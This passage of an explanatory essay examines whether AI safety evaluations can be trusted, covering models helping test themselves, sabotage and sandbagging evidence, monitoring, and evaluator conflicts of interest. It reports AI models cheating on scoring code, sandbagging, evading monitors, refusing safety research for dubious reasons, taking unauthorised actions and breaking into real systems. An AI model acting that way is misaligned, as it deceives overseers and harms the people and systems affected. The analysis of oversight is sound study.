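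Finally, a report can match what its authors believe and still not justify its conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR, an outside group that also saw unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version and published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the expected changes. Claude's task was narrower, because Anthropic asked it to compare a report with the company's own view of the evidence. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in the August report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because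 its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Such tests would still be weak evidence even if a reviewer confirmed that the report described them accurately.

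## Whether a model can help test its own trustworthiness

If the hospital's evaluator doubts an AI grader, a pharmacist can reread the letters and decide which summaries are right. No such record exists of what a model is trying to achieve. A developer may want to know whether its model has bad aims, meaning goals that nobody intended and that could lead it to do serious harm. It has to infer the answer largely from how the model behaves in tests. If the model helped with those tests, there is an argument that they can't clear it:

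1. The model helped to build or run the tests of its own aims.
2. If its aims were bad, it could have shifted the results without anyone noticing.
3. The evidence that its aims are good comes mainly from those tests.
4. So a clean result provides little reassurance.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 debugged its own evaluations, but this only partly supports the first premise, because the debugging may not have included the tests of the model's aims.

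The second premise is about what a model could do, and strategic influence of this kind is still a hypothesis. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had seen no attempt by the model to tamper with safety testing in a way that would affect the company's risk decisions. Models do sometimes cheat on tasks, as OpenAI's o3 did when it altered the code that scored its work. But a model can cheat to get a better score on one task without a hidden aim to protect.

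### How much a clean result should reassure

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on the second premise. If a test catches a share *d* of models with bad aims, and a share *s* of sound models pass it, then

chance of bad aims after a clean result = prior × (1 − *d*) / (prior × (1 − *d*) + (1 − prior) × *s*)

The prior is the probability of bad aims before the test. Suppose it is 2%, and 95% of sound models pass. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 have bad aims and 980 are sound:

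| | Sound models that pass | Bad models that pass | Chance that a model that passed has bad aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test catches 80% of bad models | 931 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Influence cuts this to 10% | 931 | 18 | 1.9% |

A clean result makes bad aims almost five times less likely in the first case, but barely changes their likelihood in the second. If the test caught only 5% of bad models, they would pass as often as sound ones, so the result would provide no information about a model's aims.

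An evaluator usually won't know whether a bad model could have influenced the test. If the chance is one in ten, the test catches 73% of bad models on average (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%), and a clean result lowers the probability that the model is bad to about 0.6%. If the chance is one in two, a clean result lowers it only to 1.2%. So despite the circularity argument, a test still has some value unless influence is quite likely.

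A model's possible influence on a test limits how much improving the test can help. Even if the test caught every bad model that didn't influence it, a one in ten chance of influence would keep the probability that a passing model is bad at about 0.2%. Separate evidence can help more. Suppose influence has left that probability at 1.9%, and the model then passes a second test that it had no part in. If the second test catches only half of bad models and, like the first, passes 95% of sound ones, the probability falls to 1.0%.

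### What a model would need to shift a result

A model with bad aims would need to be able to do something unwanted without being noticed. Anthropic measured this with SHADE-Arena, a test in which researchers tell a model to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main job. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing and a monitor could read the reasoning, and 16% without written reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. Anthropic also noted that Opus 4.6 still got dates wrong and accidentally deleted files, which doesn't suggest it is reliable enough to keep a secret across many tests.

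METR was less sure about this case in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It expected that further training could raise the SHADE-Arena score. Its own preliminary results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes competently evade monitoring without written reasoning, and that Opus 4.6 probably could too. Another Anthropic test measured whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Opus 4.6 did poorly, but Anthropic thought it had not drawn out the model's full ability and had no confidence in the result.

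These tests are circular too, because a model could make itself look harmless by deliberately doing badly on them. Anthropic acknowledged that such sandbagging is harder to rule out for tests of sabotage than for tests of mathematics or programming, where training had rewarded the model for doing well. Anthropic considered sandbagging unlikely mainly because it already thought the model was unlikely to have bad aims.

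The model would also need an opportunity to distort the evaluation. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to score Opus 4.6's behavioural audit, so deliberately distorting the scores would have required one of those older models to cover for Opus 4.6. Debugging, however, gave Opus 4.6 itself access to evaluation code.

To protect a model, a grader would have to misjudge many transcripts, usually in separate sessions with no shared memory. At the SHADE-Arena success rate of 18%, even three independent attempts would all succeed only 0.6% of the time. Anthropic adds that different copies of Claude can communicate only through ordinary text, which people or automated monitors may read. METR replied that people may read a text without understanding its effect on a model. The need for repeated success also offers less protection for a harness, where a single piece of code can affect every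 result.

Finally, the model would have to get past human review. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the automated audit and from training. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or in other ways that didn't rely on an AI grader's scores. They found few important cases that the graders had missed, and no sign that a grader had deliberately changed a score. This is good evidence about the audit, but the researchers read only a handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test Anthropic used to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide bad aims.

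Code review is less complete. Anthropic requires a person to review code before it enters shared codebases, but research code enters them less consistently than infrastructure code does, and evaluation code could belong to either group. Anthropic also tested whether Claude, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. A few small experiments found nothing concerning, but they relied largely on Opus 4.5 for grading. METR had a similar problem in its Hugging Face investigation and admitted that deceptive analysis agents could have misled it.

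### Evidence from outside the tests

The third premise is too strong if developers have other good reasons to think a model's aims are sound. Anthropic's first such reason for Opus 4.6 was its experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5. People had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for important work, and neither Anthropic nor outside researchers had seen signs that it consistently pursued bad aims. Anthropic considered the two models similar enough for this record to count in Opus 4.6's favour. But METR, which saw confidential details of the changes in scale and training, thought the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

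A good record in use also doesn't rule out that a model is waiting for a better moment to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but thought models were very unlikely to wait like this without earlier, clumsier failures that gave a warning.

Knowledge of how a model was trained is another source of evidence about its trustworthiness. Anthropic argued that its training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. It had also deliberately trained some models to misbehave, and found it hard to produce one with consistent, well-hidden bad aims. In one case, researchers needed intensive extra training to stop the model from readily confessing.

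Part of this evidence also came from Claude. To check that the tasks were narrow, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 rate each one from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or large-scale influence on the world. No task scored above 18. METR reported that the scan failed on 4% of the tasks and that people did a basic check of those. It recommended using several different language models for reviews like this, ideally with people verifying their judgements.

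METR also thought Anthropic's argument focused too much on reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Bad aims could plausibly come from earlier stages too, such as learning from ordinary text.

Outside testers have found problems that developers missed. AISI found that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it tested the two models slightly differently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more serious case, which AISI reported in August of that year. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, with the usual safeguards off, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

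These findings show that outside tests can find problems, so a favourable result from one has some value. But using an outside tester doesn't solve every problem. Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 before its release and couldn't draw meaningful conclusions, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

Ordinary public use provides evidence that does not come from a designed evaluation. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been available for weeks without a major incident. But this evidence arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed misalignment risks from the agents these companies use internally.

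### Anthropic's case for low risk

In February, Anthropic judged the risk that misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 would substantially contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low but not negligible". The part of its argument that concerned the model's aims had three claims, and METR gave a verdict on each:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent bad aims | Mostly agree |
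| Its tests found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from those tests | Uncertain |

The third claim, which contradicts the circularity argument's second premise, is the one METR was least willing to accept. METR still agreed with the overall rating, but it criticised Anthropic for relying on artificial scenarios without studying more deeply how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour.

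Anthropic relied on tests of the model's aims, but also argued that monitoring and security would probably stop a model with bad aims before it could cause a catastrophe. These protections were weak for some risks, including the risk that a model might quietly do poor work on safety research across many tasks. Anthropic rated monitoring as weak protection against this risk and the model's lack of bad aims as strong protection. METR objected that Anthropic's tests weren't sensitive enough to support so much confidence, and made the same objection about two other risks. If the tests were wrong about the model's aims, Anthropic would have little other protection against the model quietly doing poor safety research.

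Anthropic also gave conditions under which its February argument would stop applying. One was that models did nearly all the work in a critical area of safety research and no human expert routinely reviewed it closely enough to spot serious problems. Another was a SHADE-Arena score above 60%. These conditions make the argument easier to test, though the first depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how closely its staff review the work.

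Anthropic kept a similar rating for several months. In April, it rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In July, it also rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low.

The August Risk Report raised the rating to "low". Its argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills a model would need to undermine oversight without being detected. If models can't hide bad behaviour well, finding none is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the report's other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false, and said it was concerned that this claim might be wrong.

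It also said that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of very low, but had raised the rating because it was less certain. The new rating therefore reflects doubt about the evidence more than a discovery of bad aims.

### The critics' case

Readers of the Opus 4.6 system card raised the circularity objection within days of its release in February. Anthropic's reassurance that it had found no dangerous aims depended on evaluations that the model might have affected. Peter Wildeford, who forecasts AI developments, was concerned that Opus 4.6 or other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation, and thought Anthropic's reasons for ruling out a higher level of capability were flimsy.

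Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought that releasing Opus 4.6 was probably fine, but he no longer trusted Anthropic's procedures to reveal a problem serious enough to stop the release of a future model. He also argued that a series of clean results could be misleading. As models get better at deception, a developer would keep getting the same clean results, at first because the models weren't deceiving anyone and later perhaps because their deception was succeeding.

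Mowshowitz went further in August. He agreed that strong covert capabilities were probably absent for now, but pointed out that the evidence came from evaluations, which a model with such capabilities might recognise. He thought evaluation awareness would undermine the tests most when a model was dangerous. Anthropic's arguments were weaker than he had expected, which left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, and he was inclined to call it medium.

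Mowshowitz also doubted that monitoring would fill the gap. Anthropic checks its staff's use of Claude in two stages, and the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two of Anthropic's tests of this system, the second stage also discarded most of the real cases the first had caught. Mowshowitz thought this was tolerable if the losses were random, but a serious problem if they followed a pattern a model could predict.

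Anthropic's evidence is less circular than the system card made it look. People read many of the audit transcripts, an older model did the scoring, and METR reached the same overall rating after seeing unpublished material. This answers the charge that Claude simply cleared itself. It answers Mowshowitz's worry about future models less well, because people might do a smaller share of the checking as models improve. An older model's judgement is also only as reliable as the evidence that it was sound. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic relied mainly on dozens of hours of human review, supported by the model's good behaviour in real use.

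### Ordinary mistakes need no bad aims

An accidental bug can also make an evaluation miss a dangerous model. If a bug cuts detection from 80% to 10%, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a model has bad aims after a clean result at 1.9%, the same as if the cut were deliberate. Accidental bugs are the more likely explanation for most faults in evaluation code because they don't require skill, secrecy or a plan.

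In July 2026, for example, Anthropic used AI agents to look for cybersecurity incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three cases where a model had broken into a real system. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed another set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth case. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, shortly before Anthropic published its reassuring assessment of that model. The evidence about Opus 4.6 was therefore incomplete for seven months, though nothing suggests that the search agents hid the case.

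Mistakes can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 would probably have scored lower without them. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undiscovered faults.

Audits of deliberately misaligned models give a rough measure of ordinary misses. In three such exercises, Anthropic's automated audit, with some human help, identified 7 of 10 models, 4 of 4, and 3 of 3. One of the three models it missed was sandbagging on research. The total is 14 of 17, or 82%, close to the 80% in the example. But these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and the exercises were too different for the combined figure to be precise.

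It also can't settle the circularity argument. These exercises show how often an audit catches a bad model that didn't help build or run the audit. They could expose an ordinary bug in the audit, because the bug would affect their results too. Strategic influence would appear only if a model with bad aims had also worked on the audit, and Anthropic doesn't describe giving any of the 17 models that job.

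## Conflicts of interest among developers, evaluators and tool suppliers

An evaluation can mislead even when the model under test has no bad aims, because the people running the test may benefit from a particular result. An evaluator has a conflict of interest when something it wants, such as money, access or a future contract, could depend on what it reports. Even an honest evaluator can have one. If the hospital's pharmacist is married to an employee of Model A's developer, the conflict exists even if the pharmacist grades every summary fairly, and the hospital can't easily tell whether the grades are fair.

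Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes a test from METR's own policy. METR's staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and how the person involved contributed to the work. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. A test based on trust makes sense because readers usually have to decide whether to rely on a report without knowing whether a conflict affected it.

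### Developers that test their own models

A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can test it long before outsiders see it. It also loses money if a bad result delays the release.

A team that investigates only disappointing results can bias its scores without any dishonesty. Suppose a model's true score is 80%, and the evaluation harness is equally likely to have no bug, a bug that adds five points or a bug that removes five. The team will fix the bug that removes points but miss the one that adds them. Over many such evaluations, its published scores will average 81.7%.

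Developers sometimes make choices that don't favor their own models. Anthropic used the higher of two scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, although the lower one would have made Claude look better. But outsiders can credit a developer for such choices only if it discloses them.

### Outside evaluators that need access and money

An outside evaluator has no model to sell, but it needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models, training records and internal transcripts, and the developer can refuse that permission for the next evaluation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

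Gyges also points to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under similar rules.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports more such ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and has said it takes no funding from the leading developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always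 been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluate their models. Such ties are therefore hard to avoid, but they can still do harm.

Some developers fund their own evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the developer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, which makes it a major customer of the company it will evaluate. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

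A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, so it may meet this definition. But the people whose jobs the contract pays for depend on that money more than Accenture does.

### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

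METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face hack describes the terms of the work in unusual detail:

| Term | What METR and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, 2026, and there were seven questions to answer |
| Left out | Earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, although the first plan was for two days |
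| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms in general, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |

METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI used its right to redact and allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

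OpenAI's comments on the draft went beyond these redactions, and METR responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, METR said that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It acknowledged that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction.

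METR still stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. It also says OpenAI was very forthcoming. OpenAI invited the investigators back after METR raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. METR thinks the larger datasets greatly strengthened the report.

The footnote is rare direct evidence that a conflict of interest affected an evaluation, though METR says it affected only how the findings were presented. The findings were unfavorable to OpenAI, since they describe about 700 of its agents attacking another company. But readers who skim a report rely heavily on its emphasis, and outsiders can't compare the drafts to see how much changed.

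The limited scope could also mislead readers who don't notice it. OpenAI published its own report on the hack, informed in part by METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims, so the fact that METR investigated is not evidence that OpenAI's account is correct.

### When the developer supplies the evaluator's AI

Outside evaluators used to need a developer's permission mainly to access the model being tested. Now that AI systems do much of the grading and transcript reading, an evaluator may also need the same developer's models to do its own work, as METR did at OpenAI. Even if those models read every transcript fairly, the developer controls how much the evaluator can do with them.

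**Free credits** determine how deep an investigation can go. METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, so without credits it would have had to find $400,000 elsewhere or read far fewer transcripts. The credits also make the developer's own model the cheapest choice. Having another company's model reread a tenth of the transcripts as a check would have cost METR about $40,000 at similar prices, and METR would probably have needed OpenAI's permission to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

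**Rate limits** cap how much text a customer can send to a model each minute. METR said OpenAI gave it unusually high limits, which let it analyse the data quickly. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens each (3.9 billion in total), reading them once at 200,000 tokens a minute would take more than 13 days, about half the time between METR's first visit and the report's publication. At two million tokens a minute, it would take less than a day and a half. A developer could therefore weaken an investigation just by leaving its ordinary limits in place.

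**Model changes** can alter an evaluator's results even if the test stays the same. Suppose the hospital grades Model A's summaries every year with another model from the same developer, and 70% of the summaries are good in both years. The first year's grader accepts all the good summaries and 10% of the bad ones, so the measured score is 73%. The developer then replaces the grader with a new version that still accepts all the good summaries but also accepts 30% of the bad ones, so the score rises to 79% although the summaries haven't improved. The developer may have updated the grader for reasons unrelated to the hospital, and may not know how the update affected the score.

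When a model refuses to help with an evaluation, its developer decides whether to make an exception. Two Claude models refused to label transcripts of misbehaviour for one study, and OpenAI had to lift its cyber filters before METR could properly analyse the hack. The filters exist for good reasons, but an evaluator has to ask the company it is testing to remove them. Restrictions on helping to build advanced AI models could cause similar problems, because people who train models and people who test them write much of the same code. A university group unknown to the developer would probably find it harder to get an exception than METR did.

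An evaluator that uses the developer's service sends the developer every prompt. Unless the contract or the technical set-up prevents this, the developer could learn from them which questions the evaluator is asking and which behaviour the evaluator suspects.

Using a competitor's model to evaluate a developer's model creates a different conflict of interest, because the competitor may benefit from a bad result. An evaluator can avoid relying on either company by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model may be less capable.

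### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face hack became public, the heads of several leading developers called for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also cause harm inside the company before release, and that risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't examine any of this.

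Embedding evaluators within a developer gives them more evidence but also makes them more dependent on the developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the METR team with company equipment and workspace, and can require some sensitive findings to be redacted. The team therefore depends on Anthropic operationally, although METR as an organisation could continue without the arrangement.

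Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, saying it did so to protect information that could help other developers catch up. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it, so an evaluator's independence matters more when a developer redacts more.

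In its pilot with four developers earlier in 2026, METR had access to their most capable internal models and reported no important redactions beyond those noted in its report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16 the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models try to do so in tests or when used inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

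Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

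Suppose an employee tells Apollo that staff skipped a test before a model's internal launch, and no document records this. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report that the company declined to confirm something relevant to that launch, but not what it was. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and also gives it some control over evidence that only employees can provide.

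Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff need to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

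Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agreed that the programme doesn't meet the promise. Goodfire's part may well be valuable, but he thought it looked more like contract work than an outside check. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make safety improvements.

### Proposed rules for independence

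The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on September 18, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions, and developers have so far met them unevenly:

| What the letter asks for | What developers have done |
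|---|---|
| Evaluators that control their own reports and have no other significant business with the developer | Accenture is the largest deployment of Claude Code |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to disagree openly | OpenAI signed up four, and Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio |
| Public findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions for a few set reasons | Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence in November |
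| Protection against retaliation, including secure funding after an unflattering report | Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, according to Gyges |
| The same access as highly privileged employees | OpenAI's assessors can't read its internal Slack, according to Von Arx |

Anthropic's redactions may still comply with the letter, which allows redactions to protect "critical interests in intellectual property". A developer can describe much of its research that way. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the evaluator's findings, but ordinary free credits don't explicitly depend on them. None of the five conditions deals directly with an evaluator that relies on the developer's own models for its analysis. An evaluator could meet all five while the developer still controls its rate limits, model versions and exemptions from filters.

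The forum has also written a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It requires that the company under test have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers details such as whether any of the evaluator's staff also work for the company or its direct competitors. The forum's letter lists METR's report on its four-company pilot as an early use of the standard.

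Some evaluators also have their own rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research, for example, removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of it.

A different approach is to make the developer state clearly what the evaluator should check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims and publish the result, as independent auditors do in other high-stakes industries. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows this pattern, and one of the claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A fixed claim leaves an evaluator less room to soften a disappointing result by changing the question.

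Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face hack, is more cautious about the comparison with auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but an AI evaluator has to rely much more on judgement, which gives a conflict of interest more influence over the result.

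In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a full auditing system. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information and would examine a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. The four levels of assurance range from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Most current arrangements depend heavily on the company's cooperation, so they are much closer to the lowest level.

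*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and clear routes for raising serious problems. Regular reporting could reduce the pressure on any single report, because a company that ended the arrangement after unfavourable findings would do so publicly.

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support for evaluators is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Pooling the money would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator for a report. But if the companies also ran the fund, they could still favour lenient evaluators, since they would all benefit from easier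 tests. Independent managers would remove much of this risk.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's members are not independent enough. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluation organisations, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures".

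These ties don't all favor the same findings. A donor with shares in an AI company may gain from reassuring reports, while a charity that funds evaluators because it fears AI may be more receptive to alarming ones. A reader who knows only where an evaluator's money came from can't tell which way to correct its findings.

Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 checklist covers only simultaneous employment. It would miss an evaluator who left the company being evaluated last month, recently finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

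He gives three examples:

- One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- A former OpenAI employee who had joined METR worked on its report on the four-company pilot, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show the earlier job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote an evaluation by Transluce that covered OpenAI's GPT-4o.

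Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's assessment for the first example, so METR appears to have revealed the job talks even though the checklist question didn't cover them. The examples show that the question is too narrow, though none shows that a report was wrong. The forum could easily fix the question by asking about the past few years and about job offers. Disclosure wouldn't bar former employees from the work, which matters in a field with few experts.

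Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 forbids control by the company under test but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not rule out the work. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also argues that the standard can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back, and that it lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

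People involved in the forum answered his first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which prompted his second. He also expected to hear that some billionaires had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees had sold theirs. He answers that the public has to trust the structure, regardless of how individuals behave. This is a fair objection to calling these organisations fully independent, but a weaker reason to ignore their findings, some of which have been very unwelcome to the companies concerned.

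### What the law requires

Most outside evaluation of leading AI models is still voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developers can do this themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

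The Act gives little detail about what those experts could see. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from AI, notes that the Act mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft EU rule that the group commented on in April would specify that access covers the model's weights, the computers that run it, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The group thinks this would also limit the risk of long legal battles over access. Access under such a rule would not depend on the developer's goodwill, whereas the terms of METR's visits to OpenAI did.

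Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice are expected to bring in independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, with some exceptions. The code calls for these evaluators to have "appropriate" access, a term open to disagreement.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an evaluator, and it sets no rules for the evaluator's independence.

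At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Curi reports that the White House's AI framework is also voluntary, as is OpenAI's plan for reporting incidents to the public. Henry Papadatos, director of the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but rests only on their goodwill, which he doesn't think is enough.

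## Checks that keep an evaluation independent

An evaluator with no stake in the result can still publish a wrong score if its AI grader is lenient or its harness has a bug. Several checks can measure or prevent such errors, but all of them take human time, which evaluators hoped to save by using AI.

### Correcting a score with an anchor set

An anchor set is a collection of answers graded by both people and the AI grader. Comparing the two sets of grades shows how often the AI grader is wrong, regardless of whether the cause is random error, self-preference or a blind spot it shares with the model under test.

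From the anchor set the evaluator estimates *s*, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *f*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rearranging the earlier formula for the observed score gives the true success rate:

*p* = (observed score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the earlier example, Model A appeared to lead Model B by 72.5% to 70.6%. The correction gives the true rates, which are (0.725 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 70%, for Model A and (0.706 − 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.08), or 72%, for Model B. Model B is therefore ahead.

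In practice the evaluator has only estimates of *s* and *f*. If *f* is estimated from 100 wrong answers per model, the uncertainty in *f* alone gives the two-point gap between the models a standard error of about 1.8 points. To find 100 wrong answers per model, people would have to grade about 330 of Model A's answers and 360 of Model B's, which takes 69 hours at six minutes each. Estimating *s* from the correct answers in the same sample raises the standard error to about 2.5 points, so the evaluator still couldn't tell which model is better.

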